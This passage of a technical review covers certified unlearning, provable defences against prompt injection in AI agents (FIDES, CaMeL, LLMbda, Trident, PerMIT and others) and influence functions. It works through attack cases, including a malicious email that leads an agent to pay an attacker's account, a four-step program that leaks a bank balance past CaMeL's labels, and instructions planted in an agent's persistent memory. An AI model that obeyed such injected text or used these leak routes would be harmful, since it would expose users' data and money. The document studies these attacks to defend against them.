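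For the proof, we can imagine the same procedure starting from a model that never used the forget set. The two starting models can differ by at most 2C₀, since both lie within C₀ of zero. From then on both runs use the same data, and the noise at each step hides part of the difference between them. In the basic version, the noise must have a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

More steps spread the initial difference between the two runs over more additions of noise. But the same data produces different gradients at different weights, so each step can also move the runs further apart, and beyond T = C₀/(γC₁) additional steps are counterproductive. After the noisy steps, the developer can fine-tune on the retain set without noise, because this post-processing does not use the forget set.

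Koloskova and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, deleting a random 10% of the training data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise reduced the larger network's accuracy to almost zero, but it recovered quickly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs, while retraining from scratch took 18. The advantage shrank at higher accuracy targets, with 50% taking 23 epochs after unlearning and 30 with retraining. They also froze most of ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on public data, and unlearned only a small network on top. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this method reached 60% accuracy after 32 epochs, and retraining reached it after 34. A model trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50, because its noise had to cover the whole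 forget set as a group.

This method is harder to apply to larger networks because it adds noise to every weight at every step. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

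### Why a proof has to use the training procedure

Koloskova and colleagues place no restriction on how the developer trained the original model, so their method is widely applicable. But Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that a deletion method can make almost no use of the trained model if its guarantee holds for every possible training algorithm.

The argument uses an odd but permissible training algorithm. It trains normally unless the data contains one particular record, x, in which case it returns a blank model with every weight at zero. Suppose Ben trains on data without x, gets a normal model, and then deletes a forget set. Carla trains on the same data plus x, gets the blank model, and then deletes the same forget set along with x. Ben and Carla now have the same retain set. The proof covers both cases, so both results must be close to what the certifying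 algorithm produces from that retain set, and therefore close to each other. Carla's deletion started from a blank model, so the deletion method must do about as well from a blank model as from a trained one.

How close the two results are depends on ε. Ignoring δ, Ben's and Carla's probabilities are each within a factor of e^ε of the reference's, so they differ from each other by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or about 7.4 at ε = 1. If noisy fine-tuning from a trained model misses a certain accuracy in 1% of runs, the same fine-tuning from a blank model misses it in at most about 7.4% of runs. Someone starting from scratch could therefore get any reliable saving too, which is why Gunn describes such methods as retraining in disguise.

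The certificates are still valid, because they guarantee indistinguishability, not accuracy. But they don't justify expecting a general-purpose tool to remove the influence of deleted data from any model quickly, preserve the model's abilities and prove that it has done so. A company that bought a model without knowing how it was trained can have a proof or use substantially less computation than retraining, but not both. Gunn's result doesn't apply to Guo and colleagues' method, because their proof assumes a particular loss and a model that minimises it.

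### Fitting the noise to the case

Most of the recent progress comes from using more information about the model, the retained data or the deleted record.

Koloskova and colleagues have to add enough noise to cover the distance between any two starting models within the clipping limit, but a model trained on all the data is usually much closer than that to one trained without the forget set. Dolgova and Stich estimate this distance by training ten pairs of models, one on all the data and one without part of it, and add enough noise to cover a cautious estimate. They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the model less at each step. In one test they deleted a whole class of CIFAR-10 pictures. Their model then scored 83.4% on the remaining task, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model, and the deletion took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. The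 certificate holds only if the estimated distance is large enough. If it turns out to be too small, the developer can calculate the larger ε that the deletion achieved and doesn't have to repeat the deletion to do so.

These tests used a network of 4.36 million weights, ViT-Tiny, and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. Even VaultGemma, a small language model, is roughly 90 times as large as ResNet-18.

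Heinzler and colleagues use the retained data to set the noise. In unlearning, the actual and counterfactual runs share the same retain set, so the noise only has to cover the most that deleted records could change the result given that set. They call this quantity retain sensitivity. Suppose the clerk publishes the median of the ten records instead of the mean. The nine retained values are all 1, so the median is 1 whatever the tenth value was, and the clerk can hide the deletion without any noise. Under differential privacy, the noise must also cover other possible sets of nine records, such as five 1s and four 11s, where adding another 11 moves the median from 1 to 6.

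For the one-step Newton correction, the noise Heinzler and colleagues need is inversely proportional to the cube of the loss's curvature. If the retained data gives the loss twice the curvature assumed in the worst case, an eighth of the noise is enough. In tests on handwritten digits, their method came close to the accuracy of retraining in cases where worst-case noise left the classifier only slightly more accurate than guessing.

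The saving leaves the retained data unprotected by the certificate, because the amount of noise depends on that data. When the clerk publishes an exact median of 1, everyone learns that at least five of the nine remaining people have the value 1. A hospital that also wants to protect its other patients needs a separate guarantee for them.

Benarroch and colleagues instead fit the noise to the deleted record. In the ten-record example, a one-step correction for deleting one of the 1s is off by only about 0.011, so noise of 0.11 would be enough, compared with 0.97 for deleting the 11. In their experiment with indoor photographs, which used a linear model with 1,537 weights and 38,400 training examples, fitting the noise to each example reduced it by a median factor of 11 compared with a uniform level that would cover every example. But the amount of noise depends on the deleted record, so an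 observer who learns the amount also learns something about the record. Benarroch and colleagues calculate this extra privacy loss separately. Their certificate also covers only a single deletion request.

### One deletion after another

A hospital may receive deletion requests for years. Most certified methods compare the model it releases after the tenth request with one retrained without any of the data deleted so far. The certificate then has to cover all ten groups of records at once, so the noise or computation grows with each request. If the hospital relies on differential privacy and leaves the model unchanged, the guarantee weakens with each patient who requests deletion.

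In October 2026 the same three researchers proposed a different comparison in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026). They compare the tenth release with a run in which only the tenth group was missing from the start. In that run, the earlier nine groups were in the training data and the hospital deleted them as it did in reality. The tenth patient thus gets the promise that the first one got, that the model is almost the same as if she had never been in the data. Her certificate stays valid after later deletions because they are post-processing.

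The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with known limits on its slope and curvature. It also requires the developer to fix the deletion procedure in advance, keep no saved gradients or checkpoints that involve deleted records, and withdraw each model when she releases the next. People must choose their deletion requests without regard to the released models, and one group's request must not affect whether others make theirs.

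Under these conditions the noise does not grow with the number of requests. Each training step on a bowl-shaped loss brings two runs closer together, so the effects of old deletions fade. Some of the noise from earlier deletions also remains and helps to hide the next one. Without this reuse, accuracy in one test fell from 81.0% to 62.1%.

That test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. The training set had 279,306 images by 2,480 writers, and each of 100 requests deleted all the images by one writer. The model was a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, with ε = 0.5 for each request:

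| Method | Steps per request | Accuracy before any request | Accuracy after requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from scratch | 200 | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| New method | 5 | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| New method | 15 | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| New method | 51 | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Differential privacy, noise set for the largest writer | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6% | 79.6% |

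The last column is the average over the 100 requests, except for retraining, where it is the accuracy after the final one.

In another test, each request deleted a single image. The new method needed 5 steps per request to match the accuracy of an older method, Descent-to-Delete, which needed about 340. But the older method's certificate covers all the deleted data together, while the new method certifies each group separately. Even combined, those separate certificates do not guarantee that the model resembles one trained without any of the groups.

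This becomes a problem when requests depend on each other. Suppose a son asks the hospital to delete his record only because his mother was in the data too. He would not have asked if her record had never been there, so someone who knows only the number of requests can infer that she was a patient. The hospital must then treat mother and son as one group, or certify their requests jointly if they arrive at different times.

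Benarroch and colleagues tested what happens when a developer ignores this. They invented a user with 16 copies of a wrongly labelled image and ran a membership inference attack, which tries to decide from a model whether given records were in its training data. The certificate implies that an attacker shown two models, one trained with the user's data and one without, can tell which is which at most about 58% of the time. When the developer deleted the user's data in a single request, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. When she split the same deletion into eight requests and certified each separately, it succeeded 74% of the time. An attack on an ordinary writer stayed within the limit however she split the requests, so the failure affects unusual records more than typical ones.

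Unusual records are often the ones that matter for safety. If a developer finds 250 planted documents in her training data and deletes them one by one, each certificate compares her model with a run trained on the other 249. Because one attacker planted all the documents, the deletions are dependent, and she needs a certificate for the whole group. According to Benarroch and colleagues' formula, jointly certifying a long series of dependent requests takes about 11 times as much noise as certifying independent ones when each request gets 5 steps, and 1.6 times as much when each gets 51.

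### An observer with a single model

These certificates allow for an observer who sees every weight of the released model, knows the deletion procedure and all the other records, and has unlimited computing power. But they assume that she sees only that one model. Benarroch and colleagues require the developer to withdraw the old version because an observer who has both versions can compare them and may be able to reconstruct the deleted data.

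A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off the old version, although users may have saved some of its answers. A developer who has published the weights cannot withdraw them from people who have already downloaded them. Heinzler and colleagues note that differential privacy has an advantage here, because a model that already meets the deletion guarantee needs no second version that someone could compare with the original.

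## What can be proved about text an AI agent reads

Certified unlearning removes data that training has put into a model's weights. An AI agent also takes in emails, web pages and tool results while it works. These do not change the weights, but they enter the agent's context, the text it is working from. If a user discovers that one of the emails was malicious, they can easily delete it from the context, but the resulting run will seldom match one in which the email never arrived.

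### What a deleted passage leaves behind

To avoid rereading the whole context for every new token, a language model stores numbers for each token it has read. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the numbers for a token depend on all the tokens before it. As Wang and Liu (2026) explain in *Memory as a Cache*, a system that removes a passage therefore has to recompute the numbers for everything after it. If it only hides the passage's own numbers, the numbers for later text still depend on the passage.

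Recomputing is not enough if the agent has already acted on the passage. Suppose Alice's agent reads the malicious email, writes a note that her plumber has a new bank account, and pays a bill to that account. After Alice deletes the email and her system recomputes the stored numbers, the note is still there, and it looks like something the agent learned on its own. To get a run without the email, she has to discard everything that came after it, restore the agent's files and notes to their earlier state, and run the agent again from that point. The new run is a fresh draw from the right distribution, just as a retrained model is. But no change to the context can reverse the payment.

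Wang and Liu designed a language model, SMem, that can delete a passage exactly without recomputing the rest. It splits the context into blocks of 64 tokens, and an encoder turns each block into rows of numbers without using any other block. A separate part of the model, the reader, predicts the next token from the current block and the stored rows of earlier blocks, and it never changes those rows. Deleting a block's rows therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded the block. Wang and Liu prove this for every setting of the weights. They also prove that the memory depends only on which blocks remain, not on the order of insertions and deletions. The remaining blocks keep their position numbers, so the counterfactual run has a gap where the passage was.

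Wang and Liu planted an eight-token key and a one-token value in ordinary web text. When they later gave the model the key, it produced the right value between 3% and 82% of the time, depending on the test condition. After they deleted the block with the planted text, the rate fell to at most 0.3% in all 40 conditions, the same as if they had never planted anything. When they deleted a neighbouring block instead, the rate changed by less than four percentage points.

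Deleting a block and then generating text was 8.5 to 452 times faster than recomputing the later part of the context in an ordinary transformer. With the largest model and the longest context, it took about 0.13 seconds instead of 14 to 30 seconds. These contexts were at least 32 times longer than any in training, so the timings show how computing time grows, not how well the model would work at that length.

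The design modestly reduces prediction quality, which Wang and Liu measure by perplexity (lower is better). SMem's perplexity was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a transformer of the same size that represents word positions in the same way. It was 7.4% to 8.5% higher than that of a transformer with rotary position encoding, a stronger method. The largest models had about 1.4 billion weights.

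A developer has to choose this design before pretraining. The theorem covers only the stored memory, so if the agent summarised the malicious email in a later block, the summary stays, as does anything in the weights. In one experiment, small models had learned to copy rare words from earlier in the context. Deleting every block that contained the word lowered their accuracy from about 60% to 36%, and the remaining accuracy came from the current block and the weights. For ordinary transformers, some methods erase a passage approximately with less compute, but they need testing because they have no proof.

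### Keeping the text away from the planner

Exact deletion helps only if someone spots the malicious passage before the agent acts on it. A developer can avoid relying on detection by keeping untrusted text out of the main context from the start. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the agent opens a temporary copy of its conversation, reads the untrusted page there, and returns one answer from a fixed list. It then discards the copy, leaving the original conversation as it was. The page can still cause the copy to return a false answer from the list, and discarding the copy does not undo any email it sent. Kravchenko and colleagues state that their guarantee is not general noninterference.

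Other systems attach labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and by who may read it. Anything the agent computes from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid bank transfers that depend on untrusted data.

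Labels alone would make most agents useless, because once a model has an untrusted email in its context, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted and the policy blocks every consequential action. The usual solution, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is to use two models. A planner chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted text, while a reader reads the text but cannot call tools.

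CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines this split with labels. The planner writes a program from the user's request before either model reads any untrusted data, and the labels follow each value through the program. An injected instruction can corrupt a value that the reader extracts, but it cannot add a step to the program.

FIDES lets the planner choose each step during the run. The planner receives a variable name in place of untrusted text, and it can send the reader narrow queries about the contents. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner queries the reader about whether there is such a request and receives only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the reader puts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. An attacker can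 create a bogus event this way, but has only one bit of influence over what the planner does next.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted injections. Injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent with no policy checks and never against FIDES with its checks on. Without attacks, the basic agent completed 75% of the office tasks and FIDES 59%. With label checks but no separate reader, the basic agent completed only 37%.

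These results rely on correct labels, a sound policy and a checking program that the agent cannot bypass. Even then, Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It guarantees that secrets do not affect what an attacker sees as long as the sequence of tool calls stays the same. An attacker may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because noninterference would, in effect, forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

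CaMeL has a gap of a similar kind. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that a program can leak whether a bank balance is above some threshold. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Set two variables, "rich" and "temp", to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set "temp" to false.
3. If "temp" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, email the attacker.

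When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so "rich" keeps its public label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, no email goes out, so the attacker learns whether the balance is high or low. CaMeL also runs its programs inside an ordinary retry loop that it does not track, and an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a secret one bit at a time.

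### Noninterference for every program in a language

Garby and colleagues close these gaps with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The language labels every value, as well as the conversation with the model. They prove a form of noninterference that allows for the model's random sampling and programs that never finish.

Take two starting points that differ only in data whose labels hide it from a certain observer. For each result q that the observer can see, let μ(q) be the probability that the program finishes with q from one starting point, and ν(q) the probability from the other. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and the interpreter stops others for breaking a policy. The theorem states that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every q

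μ(q) ≤ ω(q)  and  ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the two runs are exactly equivalent for this observer. Otherwise, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all q) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 2% of runs fail to finish from one starting point and 4% from the other, the distance is at most 3%.

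In their proof, Garby and colleagues imagine a run that skips any computation that depends on hidden data and uses an empty value instead. This run is the same from both starting points, because it never uses the data that differs between them. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real runs do, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

The theorem applies to both secrets and malicious text. It limits what public outputs can reveal about a secret, such as Alice's bank balance. It also guarantees that nothing in an attacker's email can change a result labelled trusted, except by stopping the run. This holds for every program in the language, including code the model writes during the run, no matter how easily the model falls for injections. The theorem assumes that data is labelled correctly when it enters, that tools run inside the language, and that the model's responses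 depend only on chance and the conversation it receives. Because the comparison covers only final results, the theorem does not rule out leaks through timing.

An agent sometimes needs to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has a command called "endorse" that relabels it as trusted. For example, an agent might have a reader sort an email into one of eight categories and then endorse the category. An attacker who wrote the email can choose the category, which gives him three bits of influence, but he cannot insert his own text. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected however a program uses this command. Protection against malicious text depends on what is endorsed, so whoever decides that becomes a trusted part of the system.

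They also wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 67% without its policy checks and 38% with them.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is the wrong requirement for some useful agents. Suppose Alice has a calendar assistant that answers any emailed meeting request with her availability. An attacker can send a request and receive a reply that depends on her calendar. Noninterference requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on Alice's data, so the assistant violates it even when it does exactly what she wants. She could write a policy listing what the assistant may release, but she would need a new one for each task.

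Dongol avoids this problem by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that reads untrusted text but never obeys it. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, a trusted program that allows or denies each tool call. An agent leaks the difference between two possible values of Alice's data if, for some input from the attacker, what the attacker sees depends on which value is true. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting with the same memory and trusted inputs, has every leak the real agent has. The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different email to produce the same leak.

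Three examples show how this works:

- In the email-summary example, the plan never contacts the attacker, so the reference agent has no leaks. When the real agent obeys the email and puts Alice's account number into a web address, it creates a leak and fails the test.
- Suppose that Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email makes no such request but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. It passes anyway, because the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting.
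- Now suppose that the agent also has a password reset code in its memory, and the email tells it to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the real agent fails.

The second example also shows how lenient the standard is, since the agent did something for this email that Alice had not authorised. An agent that tells people whether they have guessed a four-digit code shows this more clearly. If an injection makes it send the code itself, the attacker learns the whole code from one email. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that gets different answers from the reference agent. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, which this agent fails, in which the attacker's input to the reference agent may not depend on the secret.

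Dongol's main positive result is the fence theorem. A fence is a rule that removes certain tools the first time the agent reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool an injection could make the agent call, and nothing restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The fence must remove the tools immediately, because if the agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and only then loses its email tool, it can send an injected message in the meantime.

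The theorem assumes that each injection makes the agent issue a single tool call. If an injection can instead overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, a fence may not be enough. The attacker may choose when the model obeys, but his choice cannot depend on the secrets or on which calls the monitor denies. The theorem also assumes that he sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and it compares only runs in which he receives the same number of messages between one read and the next. An agent that handles a series of requests can regain access to its tools by starting a new session for each request, provided that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

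The trusted parts include the planner, the program that carries out the plan, and the monitor, which must see every read and call. Attackers must also be unable to write to Alice's trusted sources, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. Showing Alice an answer must have no effect that the attacker can see. The EchoLeak attack violated this condition because displaying the answer was enough to send out the user's data.

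A fence can also make an agent useless. If it blocks the email tool after the agent reads an email, the agent cannot reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same fence and loses the tool too. A monitor that denies every call is perfectly secure by this standard, much as a deletion method that sets all weights to zero satisfies the loosest definition of certified unlearning. Developers could instead remove instructions from the email before the model reads it, but if they use a trained model to do this, they have to test whether it works.

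Relative security does not rule out an injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files without revealing anything, because that is a hijacking and not a leak. The framework also does not apply to agents that choose every tool call as they go. These agents have no plan before they read the untrusted text, so a reference agent would have nothing to follow.

### Limiting how many runs an attacker can choose from

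An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read untrusted text. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to handle whatever a caterer requests by email and to pay from the team account. If every decision after reading the email inherited its untrusted label, the agent would soon be unable to do anything.

Trident lets the email influence the planner and measures how much. The planner asks a separate model questions about the email, each with a fixed set of permitted answers. An answer from k possibilities uses up log₂ k bits of a budget β. Learning whether a query or tool call succeeded uses up one bit of a second budget σ if the outcome could depend on hidden text. The planner can pass free text to a tool but cannot read it.

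Whether the email contains an invoice is a question with two answers and costs 1 bit. Asking which of three approved vendors sent it costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The attacker can produce at most 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of answers, which is 2 to the power of 2.58. The same multiplication works for any number of questions, and everything else that the planner sees is independent of the attacker. So if the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all random choices stay fixed, the attacker can choose among at most

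2^(β+σ)

observable traces. A trace lists the planner's proposals, the replies it received and the calls the system executed.

With both budgets at zero, only one trace is possible, so the email cannot change it. This is noninterference for the trace. With larger budgets, the bound limits how many different traces an attacker can cause, whereas differential privacy limits how much more likely he can make any one of them. A budget of 20 bits allows about a million traces, and the attacker may need only one harmful trace.

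*Trident* therefore includes a second theorem, that every executed call obeys a policy an administrator wrote before the task began. In the example, the policy allows payments only to vendors on file and only up to $5,000. This stops an injected request to pay the attacker's own account, but someone could still inflate the amount on the invoice, because the amount is sealed text, which can differ between runs with the same trace. The caterer could then receive up to $5,000 for a much smaller bill.

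Trident's theorems hold even if all three of its language models misbehave. They do require trust in the monitor, the administrator's policy, the approval screen and the user who responds to it, and the tools, which must correctly report facts such as who sent an email. In tests on 45 tasks whose plans depend on untrusted text, Trident completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. With a human approving unusual calls, no tested attack succeeded. The main tests set the budgets too high to restrict anything, so they are evidence that the policies and the separation of the models work, but they don't show whether a tight budget is useful.

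### Memory that lasts across sessions

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker can use a single web page to plant an instruction in these notes, and the agent may act on it weeks later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) proves two theorems about such memory. As in FIDES, the planning model handles untrusted notes only by reference and cannot see them directly. To release a note, a person has to confirm its exact text on a screen that also shows its source.

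One theorem concerns actions. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as a payment, is either something the user typed or something that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The other compares two runs with the same trusted starting state, the same user input and the same random choices. The untrusted notes may differ in any way. If D is everything the system displays to the user, including the user's decisions, and B is everything the planning model does, then for runs 1 and 2

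D₁ = D₂  implies  B₁ = B₂.

A malicious note therefore cannot change what the agent does unless it also changes what the user sees. Once the display differs, the theorem does not limit how much the agent's behaviour can change, so the protection depends on whoever reviews the screen noticing the note's influence. It also depends on the display showing the text faithfully, nobody being able to alter stored notes, and labels correctly recording where each note came from.

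A confirmation covers one value for one tool, but not the purpose or the other values in the same call. Suppose Alice confirms a $40 payment to her plumber and later a $2,000 payment to her landlord. The agent could then pay the plumber $2,000 without asking her, because she has already confirmed the plumber's account and the $2,000 amount for the payment tool.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time against some undefended agents. When a language model reviewed the confirmations, no attack succeeded against any of the four agents tested. But a reviewer that accepted everything also kept the success rate at 10% or lower, so few of these attacks tested the reviewer's judgement. Jiang and colleagues leave open how well reviewers would do against attackers who keep adapting their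 text to get past them.

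## Estimating the missing run with influence functions

A company that suspects a document in its training data can retrain its model without the document and compare the two models. It cannot do this for each of a billion documents, and a large language model may be too expensive to retrain even once. Influence functions are a cheaper way to estimate what the counterfactual run would have produced, using the model the company already has. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang first applied them to machine learning in 2017.

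### The formula at the lowest point of the loss

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) set out the derivation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Suppose that training minimises the average loss J(θ) over N examples, where θ stands for the weights, and that it has reached a single lowest point θ*. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on the example we want to remove. We can remove it gradually by minimising

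J(θ) − (w/N) · ℓ(θ)

while w rises from 0, where the example counts in full, to 1, where it no longer counts. At the lowest point the gradient is zero, so for every w

∇J(θ) = (w/N) · ∇ℓ(θ).

Differentiating both sides with respect to w, at w = 0, gives H · dθ/dw = (1/N) · ∇ℓ(θ*), where H is the curvature of J, the matrix of its second derivatives. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the rate at which the weights move as the example fades out. The last step is to choose a quantity f to measure, such as the model's loss on a test question, and multiply by its gradient:

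change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(θ*).

The example's gradient gives the direction in which the example was keeping the weights from moving. The inverse curvature determines how far the weights can move that way before the average loss rises much, and the gradient of f converts that movement into a change in the measured quantity.

In the running example of nine 1s and one 11, the mean is 2, which is the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the records x. The 11, the record to remove, has a gradient of 2 − 11 = −9. The curvature is 1, and f is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The formula predicts a change of −9/10, from 2 to 1.1, while the true mean without the record is 1.0.

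The error comes from assuming that the mean keeps falling at its initial rate. As the 11 loses weight, the total weight shrinks too, so each further reduction lowers the mean by more. The rate of change is −0.9 at the start and about −1.11 at the end.

### Why the errors grow for groups

Now suppose eight people have the value 1 and two have the value 11, so the mean is 3. Each 11 has a gradient of 3 − 11 = −8 and an estimated effect of −0.8. Adding the two estimates gives a predicted mean of 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 after both are removed. The true mean is again 1.0, so the error has grown from 0.1 to 0.4.

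Removing k of N records changes a mean by the sum of their gradients divided by N − k. The estimates divide by N instead, so they capture only (N − k)/N of the true change. With ten records, that is 90% after removing one, 80% after removing two and 50% after removing five.

This can matter even when the group is a few documents among billions, because the error depends on how much of the curvature the group supplies in the relevant direction, and a small group can supply most of it. The 250 planted documents in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments were a tiny share of the training text, but they may have been almost the only text that affected how the model responded to the trigger phrase. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that the standard formula tends to underestimate the effect of removals even in logistic regression, especially when the model has at least about as many weights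 as training examples.

### What the estimate means for a neural network

Neural networks violate the derivation's assumptions. Their loss has many low points, training usually stops before it reaches one, and the curvature matrix may have no inverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

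Bae and colleagues divided the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts. Three of them arise because the formula describes a different run from the one people have in mind:

- Retraining normally starts from random weights and can end at a different low point, while the formula describes a small move from the current weights.
- Practitioners add a damping term λ to the curvature to make it invertible, which has the same effect as penalising any move away from the current weights.
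- If the original training stopped early, retraining to the end also includes the training that was left to do.

Suppose the clerk's program stops early, at 3, before reaching the ten records' mean of 2. If he then removes the 11 and trains to the end, the result falls from 3 to 1, but half of that fall comes from the further training and would have happened even with the 11 still there.

The other two parts are errors in the ordinary sense. One comes from extrapolating in a straight line, and the other from approximating the inverse curvature. For most of the networks tested, these were at least ten times smaller than the first three.

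Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of weights that minimises

(1/N) · Σᵢ D(yᵢ, yᵢˢ) − (1/N) · ℓ(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ is the current weights, whether or not training has finished. The trained model's output on training example i is yᵢˢ, and the output with the new weights is yᵢ. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at yᵢ lies above its straight-line approximation at yᵢˢ. For the clerk's squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were, the second makes the model fit the removed example worse, and the third keeps the weights close to their current values. For the clerk who stopped at 3, with no damping, the response is 2.11. The influence formula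 gives 2.2, which is close to the response but far from the 1 that further training would reach.

To test this on networks, they deleted one random training example at a time from a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They did this 20 times for each network. These are the correlations between the formula's predicted changes in test loss and the changes that they measured in three ways:

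| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only twenty deletions, unrelated numbers would often show correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, but the contrast between the last column and the other two is much too large for chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually assume.

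The different question may be good enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples, but not for a guarantee about a counterfactual run, because the proximal Bregman response starts from a model that the example has already shaped. If a document changed how the model learned from everything after it, those changes are part of θˢ, and the first and third terms preserve them. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that someone who has only the final model should treat attribution as measuring how sensitive that model is to each training example.

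### Approximating the curvature of a language model

For a model with a billion weights, the curvature matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) takes the proximal Bregman response as its target and replaces the curvature matrix with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI. G is computed by treating the model's outputs as linear functions of the weights, so it includes only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature in any direction, so adding λI with a positive λ makes it invertible.

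G is still far too large. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of G by combining two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's axes but uses the measured size of the gradients to correct the curvature along each one.

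Storage is a further problem, since each training example has a gradient as large as the model itself. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress the gradients for a model with 32 billion weights from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes per example. They checked their method against retraining on GPT-2. Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so for these they measured how well their rankings agreed with those of uncompressed EK-FAC, which is itself an estimate. Across their GPT-2 configurations, closer agreement with EK-FAC correlated with better predictions of retraining (0.84 and 0.95 for two measures of agreement), but whether this also holds for larger models is unknown.

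### Tests against real retraining

The usual benchmark is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure some quantity, such as its loss on a test question.
3. Use the estimate to predict the same quantity for each subset.
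4. Rank the subsets by measured value and by predicted value, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means that the estimate ranks every subset correctly, but the sizes of the predicted changes can still be wrong. If the clerk removed random halves of his dataset, each predicted change would be half the true one, and the score would still be 1. The score is also computed only from random removals, and a random 1% of a dataset seldom contains all the copies of a document or all the documents from one attacker.

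Even so, common methods score poorly. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped 1% of the data for a small image classifier, existing methods scored about 0.25, and for a fine-tuned language model with two billion weights they did no better than guessing. The predictions from EK-FAC, one of the methods tested, had the wrong order of magnitude.

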